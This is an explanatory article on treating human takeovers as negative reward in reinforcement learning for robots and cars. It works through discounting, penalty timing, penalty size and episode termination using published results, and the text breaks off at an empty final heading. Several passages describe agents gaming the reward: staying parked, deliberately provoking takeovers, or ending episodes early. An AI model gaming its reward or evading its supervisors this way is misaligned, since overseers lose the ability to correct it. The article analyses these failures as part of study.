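# Human takeovers as negative reward in reinforcement learning

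## What is a human takeover, and why use it as a reward signal?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, acts, receives a number called a reward for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. While a robot or a car is still learning, a person often watches over it and takes the controls mid-run when it behaves badly. This is called a takeover, or intervention. Since 2017, several research groups have used takeovers as a training signal. Either the agent receives a negative reward for what it did just before the person stepped in, or the run ends there and the agent misses any reward that would have followed.

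*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that human drivers oversee self-driving cars and take control when they expect the system to perform badly, much as a licensed driver sits beside a learner. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. If the car copied the driver, it would learn to brake hard at the last moment. If it is instead penalised for the behaviour that led to the braking, it can learn to keep its distance and avoid the emergency.

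### The vocabulary, with a car and a truck

The state s is the situation at one moment, including the car's speed, its lane, and the distance to the vehicle ahead. An action a is what the car does next, such as holding its speed or easing off. The policy π is the rule the car uses to pick an action in each state. After each action, the car receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single delivery trip.

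Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead to γᵗ times its size, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value V(s) of a state is this expected sum when the car starts in s and follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same sum when the car first takes action a, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on. The two fit together in one equation:

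Q(s, a) = r + γ × (expected V(s′))

Now suppose there is a stationary truck in the road. The car covers ten metres per step if it holds its speed. At twenty metres from the truck it is too late for a gentle stop, so whatever the car does there, the safety driver brakes at the next step and the car's action earns −1. All other rewards are 0, nothing after the takeover counts, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under a policy of always holding speed, the value is −1 at twenty metres, −0.9 at thirty and −0.81 at forty. Easing off at thirty metres would bring the car to a smooth stop with no takeover, so that action has a Q-value of 0. Since 0 is higher than −0.9, the car changes its policy to ease off at thirty metres.

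The penalty applied to one action at twenty metres, where no action could have helped, but it changed an earlier decision. This backward spread is the main reason to treat a takeover as a reward and not just as a label on a single bad action. However, once the car eases off at thirty metres, holding speed at forty also has a Q-value of 0, because it no longer leads to a takeover. The reward therefore gives the car no reason to be more careful than its supervisor's habits require.

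### Learning from actions that someone else chose

During a takeover, the person chooses the actions instead of the agent's policy. Off-policy learning can still use these actions because its updates don't depend on who chose them. An off-policy algorithm takes a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) depends on what the current policy would do next. The algorithm stores transitions in a replay buffer and samples them repeatedly, so it can use a minute of human driving in many updates. Luo and colleagues add all transitions to the data, including the person's. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL, a system for training robots with human takeovers, keeps the person's corrections in two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's running experience.

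Storing a human action in the buffer does not mark it as good. If takeovers are the only source of reward, the Q-value of the safety driver's emergency braking depends on how soon and how often further takeovers tend to follow it, so a clumsy correction can get a low value. However, Luo and colleagues admit that a mixture of human data and the agent's own is not necessarily easy to learn from.

### Three ways to take over

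The narrowest form of takeover is the block, which replaces a single action. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a person sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty. The agent chooses again at the next step. The person's decisions also served to train a "Blocker", a classifier that later replaced the person. A block helps only when changing the action at the last moment can still prevent the harm. In the video game Pong, a paddle about to enter a forbidden zone can still move away, but a point is often lost because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. Driving involves both mistakes that can be corrected at the last moment and mistakes that must be caught earlier.

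In a temporary takeover, the person acts for as long as necessary and then hands control back. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a real car. The human expert took over by turning a steering wheel and returned control by pressing a button. A takeover need not end the episode. In *RAPID* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, a takeover adds a penalty and switches the controller, but later rewards still count towards the value of the robot's earlier actions.

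An emergency stop halts the episode. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, picture it as a large red button. Formally, the episode ends with no further reward, which is the maximum penalty when rewards are never negative. They suggest that people find stops more natural to give than suggested actions or grades, and that the signal may therefore be less noisy. However, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) observe in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a stop indicates that a behaviour should not continue but does not specify what the agent should do instead.

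A person's actions during a takeover are distinct from the signal the learning algorithm derives from them. A supervisor may steer a robot out of trouble for several seconds while the algorithm records only that a takeover occurred.

### When the person steps in, and what the person then does

A takeover with a correction contains two kinds of information. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write them as two functions: a gate g, which gives the probability that the person intervenes after the recent course of events, and a human policy π_h, which gives the action the person then takes. The behaviour that an onlooker sees is a mixture of the two parties:

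π′ = g × π_h + (1 − g) × π

A person can be good at judging when to take over but poor at the task itself. A passenger who parks badly may still notice that the car is drifting towards the kerb. Luo and colleagues allow for this in their simulated supervisors, which act by an expert policy but judge the agent by the Q-values of a separate reference policy that may be much better than the expert policy.

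In robot manipulation, both the timing of a takeover and the human's actions during it can be useful. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a difficult part of the task, and hand back control once it is through. The timing therefore shows where the task is difficult, and the actions show a way through.

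*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats both intervening and not intervening as evidence about how good the state and the action are. On a driving task, its method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık adds that the lack of a takeover counts as approval only if the person was present and able to intervene. Bıyık also objects to giving every takeover the same penalty, because that discards how the person corrected the robot and what the person was trying to achieve. This objection is strongest for emergency stops and for algorithms that store only the penalty. It is weaker when the corrections go into a replay buffer, because the agent then has a record of what followed from them.

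### Copying the corrections

The older way to use a takeover is imitation. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to predict the expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Small errors then compound, because one mistake takes the agent into states that the expert never visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that an agent that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 100 mistakes, one at every step. The paper proposes DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the agent acts, the expert gives the right action for the states the agent reached, and the agent retrains on the old and new data together. These steps are then repeated. If the agent errs in 1% of the states that it reaches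 itself, and the expert could recover from any such error with an additional loss of at most u, the total additional loss over 100 steps is at most u × 100 × 0.01 = u. In a kart-racing game, the agent never fell off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger, while behavioural cloning did not improve with more data.

DAgger is awkward for people because the expert has to name actions while someone or something else is driving, and may never feel their effect. Kelly and colleagues argued that this makes the expert's chosen actions worse, and that passing control back and forth at random makes the steering seem to lag. Their variant, HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), lets the person decide when to take over, gives them sole control until they hand it back, and learns only from their actions during that time. On a test car driving among simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never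 left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that the results carry little statistical weight because there were so few drives.

Nothing in either variant pushes the agent to do better than its teacher. The guarantee from Ross and colleagues is relative to the expert's performance, so with a mediocre expert it guarantees only mediocre driving. Real corrections are often mediocre. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm, their corrections were worse than both the actions of a trained reference policy and full human demonstrations. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) nevertheless argues that copying gives better guidance than learned Q-values in states where people correct reliably, and that elsewhere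 well-learned Q-values can take the agent beyond what the person can do.

### What the penalty offers

A takeover penalty requires less of the supervisor because, as Luo and colleagues observe, people can often tell that something has gone wrong without knowing the best way to fix it. Engineers also don't have to write a reward for the task, which can be hard. A person can see at a glance whether a robot has unfolded a cloth, but it is difficult to write a program that scores the unfolding from camera images. The person's decision to step in replaces that score. Luo and colleagues named their version reinforcement learning via intervention feedback (RLIF).

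*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) showed how much a robot can learn from the timing of takeovers alone. A person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot along sidewalks and disengaged it when it hit something, was about to, or strayed into a street or driveway. The person then steered it back and re-engaged it. Six hours of this yielded 17.4 km of data with 1,926 disengagements. A neural network learned from the data to predict how likely a disengagement was, given a camera image and a planned series of steering commands, and the robot followed the plan with the lowest predicted risk. On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, it travelled an average of 87.5 m before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 m for behavioural cloning trained on the same data.

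In the same comparison, Kahn and colleagues also trained an earlier reinforcement learning method, by Kendall and colleagues, with a reward of −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the simplest form of takeover penalty, the robot got 2.0 m. Part of the failure may come from the reconstruction of the method, since Kendall and colleagues had not released their code. Still, the best and worst results came from the same human signal, so the success of LaND is evidence that takeovers are informative, but it is little evidence about whether a penalty alone is enough to make use of them. Recent robot systems tend not to rely on the penalty alone. Both *RAPID* and *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for dexterous robot hands, combine it with a reward for completing the task.

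Another reason for caution about the sidewalk robot is that it chose only its heading, so it could not avoid disengagements by standing still. If the only reward is a penalty for takeovers, a car that controls its own speed can get the best possible score by staying parked. Milder versions of this problem are likely wherever supervisors take over only for serious trouble. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), for example, the installer overseeing the assembly robot does not step in for mildly inefficient behaviour, so a takeover penalty would give the robot no incentive to work efficiently. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) leaves takeovers out of the reward for its robot hand entirely, on the grounds that including them changes which policy is optimal and can make the robot avoid even harmless movements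 that no operator objected to.

Luo and colleagues state that the choice of when to intervene must correlate with how bad the agent's behaviour is. Pronovost and colleagues set a stricter requirement. They argue that methods that only avoid takeovers need a signal informative enough to single out the desired behaviour, which many practical settings do not provide. Takeovers are easy to count, and engineers have long treated a falling count as progress, which leaves the question of when it means that the agent is doing the task better.

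## Which steps are penalised, and by how much?

Luo and colleagues use the simplest labelling rule. If the supervisor takes over at step t, the transition from step t − 1 to step t gets a reward of −1, and every other transition gets 0. Their robot arm received ten commands a second and its operator took over by touching a 3D mouse, so the −1 applied to whatever the arm did in the tenth of a second before the touch. In simulation, they also started the agent with some recorded demonstrations and set every reward in those to 0.

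Pronovost and colleagues use the same two rewards for emergency stops, giving −1 to the transition that triggers the stop and 0 to the others. A supervisor may react to an action on one occasion and allow it on another, so the agent in effect learns from an average. An action that triggers a stop one time in four has an expected reward of −0.25.

### How the penalty reaches earlier actions

Only one transition has a reward of −1. Earlier actions are penalised through the usual update, which moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). Suppose a recorded run has 21 actions, the last of which provokes a takeover. Suppose also that the current policy would repeat the run and that nothing after the takeover counts. The first round of updates changes only the last action's Q-value, which becomes −1. In the second round, the Q-value of the action before it becomes 0 + γ × (−1), which is −0.99 if the discount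 factor γ is 0.99. Each further round carries the penalty back one more step and multiplies it by γ again. The first action, 20 steps before the last, ends up with −0.99²⁰, or about −0.82. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would get only about −0.12.

| Steps before the penalised action | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −0.86 | −0.59 |
| 20 | −0.82 | −0.54 | −0.12 |
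| 50 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.01 |

Luo and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.99. Episodes on their robot lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so even the first action of an episode would receive about 60% of the penalty for a takeover at the end.

The agent cannot yet identify the mistake from these values, because all the actions on the way to the takeover get similar ones. As with the car and the truck, it has to compare different actions in the same state. If easing off 20 steps before the takeover would have prevented it, the value of easing off is 0.82 higher than that of holding speed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is only 0.12, and errors in a neural network's estimates could easily hide it. If both actions lead to the same takeover at the same time, there is no gap, and the agent has no reason to change its behaviour at that point.

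A low discount factor also makes stalling more attractive. Delaying a takeover by ten steps reduces its discounted penalty from 1 to 0.90 when the discount factor is 0.99, but to 0.35 when it is 0.9.

### The agent's action or the person's

Under the basic rule, the −1 goes to an action that the agent both chose and carried out. The first step of the takeover, however, involves two actions, the one the agent proposed and the one the person executed, and researchers disagree about which should be penalised.

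Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, penalise the agent's proposed action. In their method, HACO, a person with a steering wheel and pedals supervises a car in a driving simulator. The agent receives no reward for the task. One value function learns to rate the person's actions above the agent's wherever the two conflicted, and a second estimates the total future penalty from takeovers. The policy is trained to maximise the first and minimise the second. During a takeover, the person's action moves the car, so the recorded next state is the result of that action. The penalty estimate therefore describes what follows when the agent proposes an action under supervision, not what the action would have done to an unsupervised car.

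Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, penalise the first human-controlled step and store the penalty with the person's action, because they want the agent to avoid the state in which it needed help. But this also lowers the estimated value of the person's corrective action. That does less harm than one might expect, because the policy learns from human-controlled steps by copying the person, without using the value estimate.

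The penalty also reaches the original mistake less directly. When the algorithm updates the value of the action before the takeover, it uses the action the current policy would take in the takeover state, not the one the person took. The penalty therefore reaches the mistake only if the policy has learned to imitate the correction, or if the neural network generalises from the person's action to the agent's. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the step before the takeover.

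### Once per takeover or at every step

The pseudocode from Luo and colleagues does not make clear whether a long takeover is penalised only once. However, their description of the simulated supervisors distinguishes the step at which a supervisor intervenes from how many steps the supervisor then stays in control. In line with this, *UniIntervene++* describes the method as turning the start of an intervention into a negative reward.

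Li and colleagues also penalise only the first step of a takeover, reasoning that the action that triggered it clearly went against the person's wishes. Wu and colleagues do the same, pointing out that the person's driving determines the states that follow, so there is no reason to treat those states as bad. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later method for autonomous driving, keeps this rule.

Whether the penalty applies to every step or once per takeover matters when takeovers differ in length. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a 14-step takeover would have a total penalty of about 13, compared with 1 for a single-step takeover. That would be sensible if people stayed in control longer after worse mistakes, but it would also penalise the agent more when a supervisor is slow or cautious. Penalising each takeover once has the opposite weakness, because the agent would receive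 a smaller penalty for one long takeover than for two short ones.

*AURA* (2026) tested a system in which a person and a navigation model share control. It replayed 29 urban scenarios and varied how long the person kept control after each takeover, from the minimum of 0.2 seconds up to three seconds. Keeping control for longer reduced the number of takeovers, because some later problems arose while the person was already in control, but it increased the total time under human control. It would therefore lower the total penalty if each takeover were penalised, and raise it if each step under human control were penalised.

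Li and colleagues compared two styles of supervision. When the person intervened rarely but for long stretches, the trained car completed 39.7% of its test drives, against 83% with shorter, more frequent takeovers. The long takeovers produced fewer penalties, but they also changed which demonstrations the car received, so the result does not isolate the effect of penalising each takeover only once.

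### How large the penalty must be

If takeovers are the only source of reward, a penalty of 10 ranks policies in the same order as a penalty of 1, but the size still matters for some algorithms. Luo and colleagues use an algorithm based on soft actor-critic, which also rewards the agent for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring. Pronovost and colleagues show that training can make takeovers more frequent if this bonus is too large relative to the penalty.

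The size of the penalty matters much more when the agent also receives a reward for the task. Wu and colleagues keep the task reward on the steps that the person controls, so the agent can benefit from a success that the person achieved. Suppose that inserting a peg gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.97. A careful robot inserts the peg in 20 steps, for a discounted reward of 10 × 0.97²⁰, or about 5.4. A hasty robot provokes a takeover at step 5, but the person inserts the peg by step 15, for a discounted reward of about 6.3. The penalty has to outweigh this difference of 0.9 for the careful robot to score higher. Since the penalty comes at step 5, it is discounted too, so it must be a little over 1.

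A penalty can also be too large. If a beginner succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the rest end in takeovers, and success earns 10 points while a takeover loses 10, the expected reward per attempt is 3 − 7 = −4. Doing nothing, which scores 0, is then better unless it is also penalised. Wu and colleagues used these values for reaching the goal and for a takeover, and penalised a crash by 10 points too. However, in their left-turn task the car also loses a point at each step for every metre per second by which it misses its target speed of 5 m/s. A stationary car therefore loses 5 points per step, and after two steps, or a fifth of a second, it has lost as many points as it would for a takeover.

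HACO has no such reward for movement, and Li and colleagues found that the form of the penalty then decided whether the car drove at all. They compared the agent's action a with the person's action h and set the cost to

C = 1 − cos(a, h)

where cos(a, h) is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, written as vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. Write an action as (steering, pedal), with negative numbers for braking. If the person brakes fully, (0, −1), and the agent was already braking firmly with a slight turn, (0.1, −0.8), the cost is less than 0.01. If the agent was accelerating, (0, 1), the cost is 2. The measure ignores how forceful an action is, so an agent that barely touches the brake pays nothing when the person brakes hard.

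After about 50 minutes of training with this penalty, during which the person drove for 27% of the steps, the car completed 83% of test drives on roads it had not seen. With a constant penalty of 1 per takeover, the trained car stayed at its starting point and completed none. With no takeover penalty, it headed straight for the edge of the road, because in training this had reliably made the person take over. Each failed version was trained only once, but both failures were extreme.

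Li and colleagues think that the constant cost often punished the agent when it was already doing roughly what the person wanted, because the person stepped in at the wrong moment. If the agent is penalised as much for moving correctly as for moving badly, standing still is its safest option. The graded cost is close to zero when the agent's action was roughly right. It can also be twice as high as the constant cost, so size alone does not explain why the constant cost failed.

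### A small penalty over several steps

*Res-HIL* combines a takeover penalty with a task reward and with imitation of the person's corrections. The robot arm starts with a policy that has learned from 20 demonstrations and stays fixed. A second policy learns to add a correction to each of its actions. When a person takes over, the second policy learns to reproduce the difference between the person's action and that of the fixed policy. The system also lowers the reward for the last few steps that the robot took on its own:

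new reward at step t − i = old reward − λρⁱ, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

Here t is the last step before the takeover, λ is the size of the largest penalty, ρ sets how quickly the penalties shrink for earlier steps, and I is the number of steps in the window. In the experiments, λ was 0.05, ρ was 0.6 and I was 3, so the penalties for the last three autonomous steps were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, counting backwards from the takeover. Only the first K takeovers in an episode led to penalties. The paper's illustration uses K = 3, but the experiments used K = 2. This limit prevents the penalties from outweighing the task reward in episodes with many takeovers, but with K = 2 a third takeover adds no penalty.

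Earlier steps receive smaller penalties because it is less certain that they contributed to the problem. However, an action's Q-value also includes the discounted penalties on later steps, so earlier actions can end up with larger total reductions. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in the experiments, and if the policy continues in the same way, the penalties lower the Q-value of the last autonomous action by 0.05, of the one before it by 0.079, and of the earliest action in the window by 0.094.

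The window in *Res-HIL* has an effect that discounting cannot reproduce, because the recorded penalty stays on an earlier action even after the policy has learned to avoid the takeover that followed. Under the basic rule, the earlier action stops looking bad once the agent has learned this, as in the example of the car and the truck.

The experiments used a UR5 industrial arm. In the peg task, the arm inserted a peg into a hole, and a harder version varied the starting angles more. In the cable task, it routed a cable around an obstacle and plugged in the end, using either two or three cameras. In the vent task, it fitted a lid into an opening, one edge first. Training took up to 20 minutes for the easy peg task and up to 45 minutes for the others. The results are averages over three training runs, with 50 test positions for each task.

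| Final success rate | Fixed policy alone | HIL-SERL | *Res-HIL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, hard | 28% | 94% | 96% |
| Vent lid | 44% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 100% |

HIL-SERL trains a complete policy instead of correcting a fixed one, so the comparison does not test the penalty. The researchers tested it in an ablation, removing one component at a time. On the easy peg task, the full system reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% in 30 minutes, had not converged, and kept needing help. Without the imitation of human corrections, it reached only 20%. The penalty made learning much faster, but imitation contributed more.

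This effect is surprisingly large for such a small penalty. The total penalty for one takeover is less than 0.1, while the reward is 10 for success and −2 for failure. The trained robot needed 2.67 seconds, or about 19 steps, for the easy peg task. At that distance from success, a one-step delay lowers the discounted reward by about 0.17, which is more than the takeover penalty. A penalty this small would not deter a robot from rushing, according to the calculation for the careful and the hasty robot.

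A likely explanation is that the penalty helps early in training. It applies to the suspect actions from the start, whereas the reward for success must propagate back from the end of the episode before it can distinguish good actions from bad ones. The ablation covers only the easiest task and one penalty size, so it does not show how the effect depends on λ, the window or K.

### Reaction delay

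A person who needs half a second to react to a robot controlled at ten steps a second will take over about five steps after the mistake. Li and colleagues point out that by then the agent may already be taking the right action to recover, and that action is penalised instead.

Backward learning can correct some of this, as it did for the car that was already too close to the truck. If the takeover would have happened whatever the agent did in those last five steps, none of the late actions looks worse than the others, and with enough data the agent learns to attribute the penalty to the original mistake.

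The repair works only if the agent has tried different actions in the late states. A robot that has trained for half an hour may have tried only braking there, and would then wrongly learn that braking is bad. The state must also include whatever the person is reacting to. If the person is reacting to the last few seconds and the agent sees only the present moment, identical states will lead to a takeover in one run and not in the next. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow a period of stalled or falling progress instead of a single bad action, so this problem would remain even if people reacted instantly. Pronovost and colleagues' theory assumes that a stop depends only on the current state and action, although their experiments include delayed reactions.

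Penalising a fixed window of steps is a crude way to allow for delay, because any fixed length will be too short for a robot that has been stuck for ten seconds and too long for one that has just slipped. The three-step window in *Res-HIL* covers just over 0.4 seconds. According to the same paper, an earlier system, Sirius, ignores a fixed number of the robot's steps before each takeover when it imitates the recorded behaviour.

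Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, instead try to locate the stretch of bad steps. They were concerned that mistakes would get undeserved credit, because when a person rescues the robot and finishes the task, the reward for success flows back through the rescue to the mistakes that made it necessary. With a reward of 10, a discount factor of 0.97 and a rescue lasting 20 steps, the mistake would have a value of about 5.4.

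Their method, PACT, first trains a model on demonstrations to estimate from the camera images and the arm's position how far the task has advanced, from 0 to 1. The bad stretch begins where this estimate is about to fall by more than a set margin, and ends when progress resumes or the person takes over. PACT then checks how much the current value estimates favour the robot's proposed action over the person's at the moment of the takeover:

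A = max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, person's action), 0)

The method subtracts a share of A from the learning target for each action in the bad stretch. The last action gets the full amount, and earlier actions get less. If the robot's action has a Q-value of 6.0 and the person's has 5.5, A is 0.5, and the target for the last action falls by that amount. Once the estimates rank the person's action higher, A is zero and nothing is subtracted. The designer therefore does not have to choose a fixed penalty.

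On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT raised average success from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5%, and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. These gains do not come only from PACT's correction to the value estimates, because it also trains the policy to move towards the person's actions and away from its own rejected ones. When Liu and colleagues removed only the correction on the insertion task, success fell from 90% to 60%. This result is stronger evidence for careful blame assignment than the overall comparison, but it depends on the assumption that the person's first action after taking over is better than the robot's.

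### When the person needs time to adjust

That assumption often fails for humanoid robots. *ROVE* (2026) trains a humanoid with dexterous hands, starting from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a supervisor sees trouble coming, the robot pauses, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment tries to match its pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then tend to hesitate, pull the hand back or take time to adjust to the robot's position. *ROVE* treats this adaptation stage separately from the recovery that follows.

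Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, which favours faster completion. Success ends the episode with a reward of 0, and failure with −500. A takeover also carries a penalty of 500, applied at the end of the adaptation stage. Rewards are not discounted, so one takeover reduces the return as much as 500 steps of delay, whereas in *Res-HIL* it reduces the return less than a single step of delay near the end of the task.

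Suppose the person takes over at step 100, has adjusted by step 120 and completes the task at step 180. At step 90, while the robot is still acting alone, the remaining rewards add up to −589 whether the penalty falls at step 100 or step 120. Moving the penalty changes the totals only for the steps in between. At step 110, while the person is still adjusting, the total is −569 if the penalty falls at step 120 and −70 if it fell at step 100. An early penalty therefore makes the person's fumbling look like part of a good recovery.

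This matters because the robot learns from the person's recorded actions as well as its own. A value model, the critic, marks the most promising 30% of action sequences as good, and the policy learns to favour similar actions. The critic also deliberately gives more weight to the better outcomes seen from similar states, which can amplify the mistake. By contrast, a penalty that comes slightly too late only makes some useful recovery actions count as bad.

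An ablation on a whiteboard-erasing task varied the timing of the penalty and the critic's horizon. The horizon is the number of steps over which the critic adds up actual rewards before using its own estimate for the rest.

| Critic horizon | Penalty falls at | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | End of adaptation | 80% |
| 50 steps | End of adaptation | 65% |
| 50 steps | Start of takeover | 50% |

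Timing accounts only for the fall from 65% to 50%, not the total drop of 30 percentage points, because the last run also used the longer horizon. With 20 trials per setting, that is a fall from 13 successes to 10, which could easily be due to chance. No run in the comparison combined the early penalty with the shorter horizon, and none left out the takeover penalty. Over three rounds of training, the full system improved from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster, but how much of this came from the penalty is unknown.

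## What changes when a takeover ends the episode?

In *ROVE* and *Res-HIL*, the episode continues after a takeover. If the takeover ends the episode instead, the agent loses the reward from later steps, which may be punishment enough without an explicit penalty. How much it loses depends on the reward for ordinary steps.

With a discount factor of γ, a reward of r at every step forever adds up to r / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, the total is 100r.

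| Reward per step | Value of continuing | Effect of ending the episode |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | Loss of 100 |
| 0 | 0 | None |
| −1 | −100 | Gain of 100 |

When a takeover ends the episode, the final step's learning target for Q(s, a) is r alone instead of r + γV(s′), so everything after the ending counts as zero. This punishes the agent only if continuing was worth more than zero. Without a task reward, a takeover therefore needs an explicit penalty. Even then, Pronovost and colleagues point out that in a landing task the agent can avoid takeovers by never approaching the ground.

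Adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best if the agent can influence how long the episode lasts, but not if the task never ends. Subtracting 2 from a reward of +1 per step turns the loss of 100 into a gain of 100. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its existence at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

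Engineers often give a robot −1 per step to make it hurry. If the robot needs 60 more steps and gets no reward for finishing, its discounted return is about −45. If a takeover ends the episode with a penalty of 10, the robot gets a higher return by provoking one immediately.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both effects in simple simulated tasks, where the reward measured how closely an agent resembled an expert. With only positive rewards, the agents failed every task and every episode ran to the time limit. With only negative rewards, they did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task where episodes could also end in other ways, their episodes were shorter but they succeeded less often.

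### Endings and cut-offs

Many training episodes end for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour, such as a time limit or the end of a test road. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination, after which there is no more reward, from truncation, a cut-off at which the agent could have kept collecting reward. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue that the target at a cut-off should still be r + γV(s′). If each step earns +1, the next state has an estimated value of 100 and γ is 0.99, the target is 1 at a termination and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 at a cut-off. An algorithm that treats time limits as terminations gives the same state a high target early in the episode and a low one at the end, and learns an inaccurate average. Using the correct target, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated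 one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends that when something other than the environment ends an episode, the learning target should still include the estimated value of the next state. Whether this applies to a human takeover depends on whether the supervisor counts as part of the environment. If the designer treats the takeover as a cut-off and adds no penalty, the target is the same as if nobody had stepped in, so the agent learns nothing from the takeover. To make a takeover count against the agent, the designer has to treat it as a termination or attach a penalty. A cut-off is better when the supervisor stops the run for an unrelated reason, such as a low battery.

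The choice also matters when each takeover gives a reward of −1 and all other rewards are 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that provokes a takeover every ten steps incurs a total penalty of about 10.5 from the first takeover onwards if its run continues. If the first takeover ends the episode, the total is 1, however well or badly the agent would have done after the person handed back control.

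### Learning to drive in a day

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car, an electric Renault Twizy, to follow a lane. The car's reward at each step was its forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. The car chose a steering angle and a target speed based on images from one forward-facing camera and its current speed and steering angle. It needed no map and no labels showing where the lane was.

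This reward avoids the parked-car problem, because standing still earns nothing, but it also rewards speed itself. The discount factor was 0.9, so driving at 5 km/h forever is worth 5 × 10 = 50. Driving at 10 km/h earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which passes 50 on the seventh step. A car that drives at 10 km/h and provokes a takeover after seven steps therefore earns more than one that drives at 5 km/h and never needs a takeover. With a discount factor of 0.99, the faster car would have to last 69 steps to come out ahead. Kendall and colleagues also ended the episode if the car exceeded 10 km/h, which limited how much it could gain from speed.

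After each takeover, the driver spent about ten seconds returning the car to the centre of the road. Meanwhile, the onboard computer made 250 updates from stored experience, which took about 25 seconds. Sometimes the driver had to intervene for a reason other than the model's bad driving, most often because someone else wanted to use the road. The driver could then undo the episode, discarding it and restoring the model to its earlier state.

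The car trained on a 250-metre stretch of private road. One version learned directly from the camera images, and another learned from a second neural network's compressed description of each image.

| Controller | Training | Takeovers on the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 |
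| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 |

The best car had driven only 195.5 metres during training, less than the length of the road. This is impressive for a signal that contained only speed and the moment of each takeover. But the table gives only the best result for each model, and the test used the training road, so the results do not show how well the car would drive elsewhere. Kendall and colleagues add that the signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rare, and that a car might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres such as a right turn in Britain.

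### Predicting disengagements

In the sidewalk experiment where this method covered only 2.0 metres, Kahn and colleagues tested a modified version. They replaced the speed reward with a takeover penalty and trained on a fixed dataset instead of letting the robot practise.

LaND treats a disengagement as a state that lasts. Its planner adds up the predicted probability of being disengaged at each of the next several steps. If a training example reaches a disengagement early, the algorithm fills the remaining steps with random actions and more disengagement signals. In a ten-step plan, a disengagement at step 3 therefore counts as eight bad steps, and one at step 9 counts as two. Ordinary driving adds no penalty and each disengaged step adds one, so a disengagement always makes a plan worse, even though there is no reward for the task.

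After Kahn and colleagues collected data on 1.3 km of new sidewalk and retrained the model, the average distance between disengagements on that stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres.

### What followed

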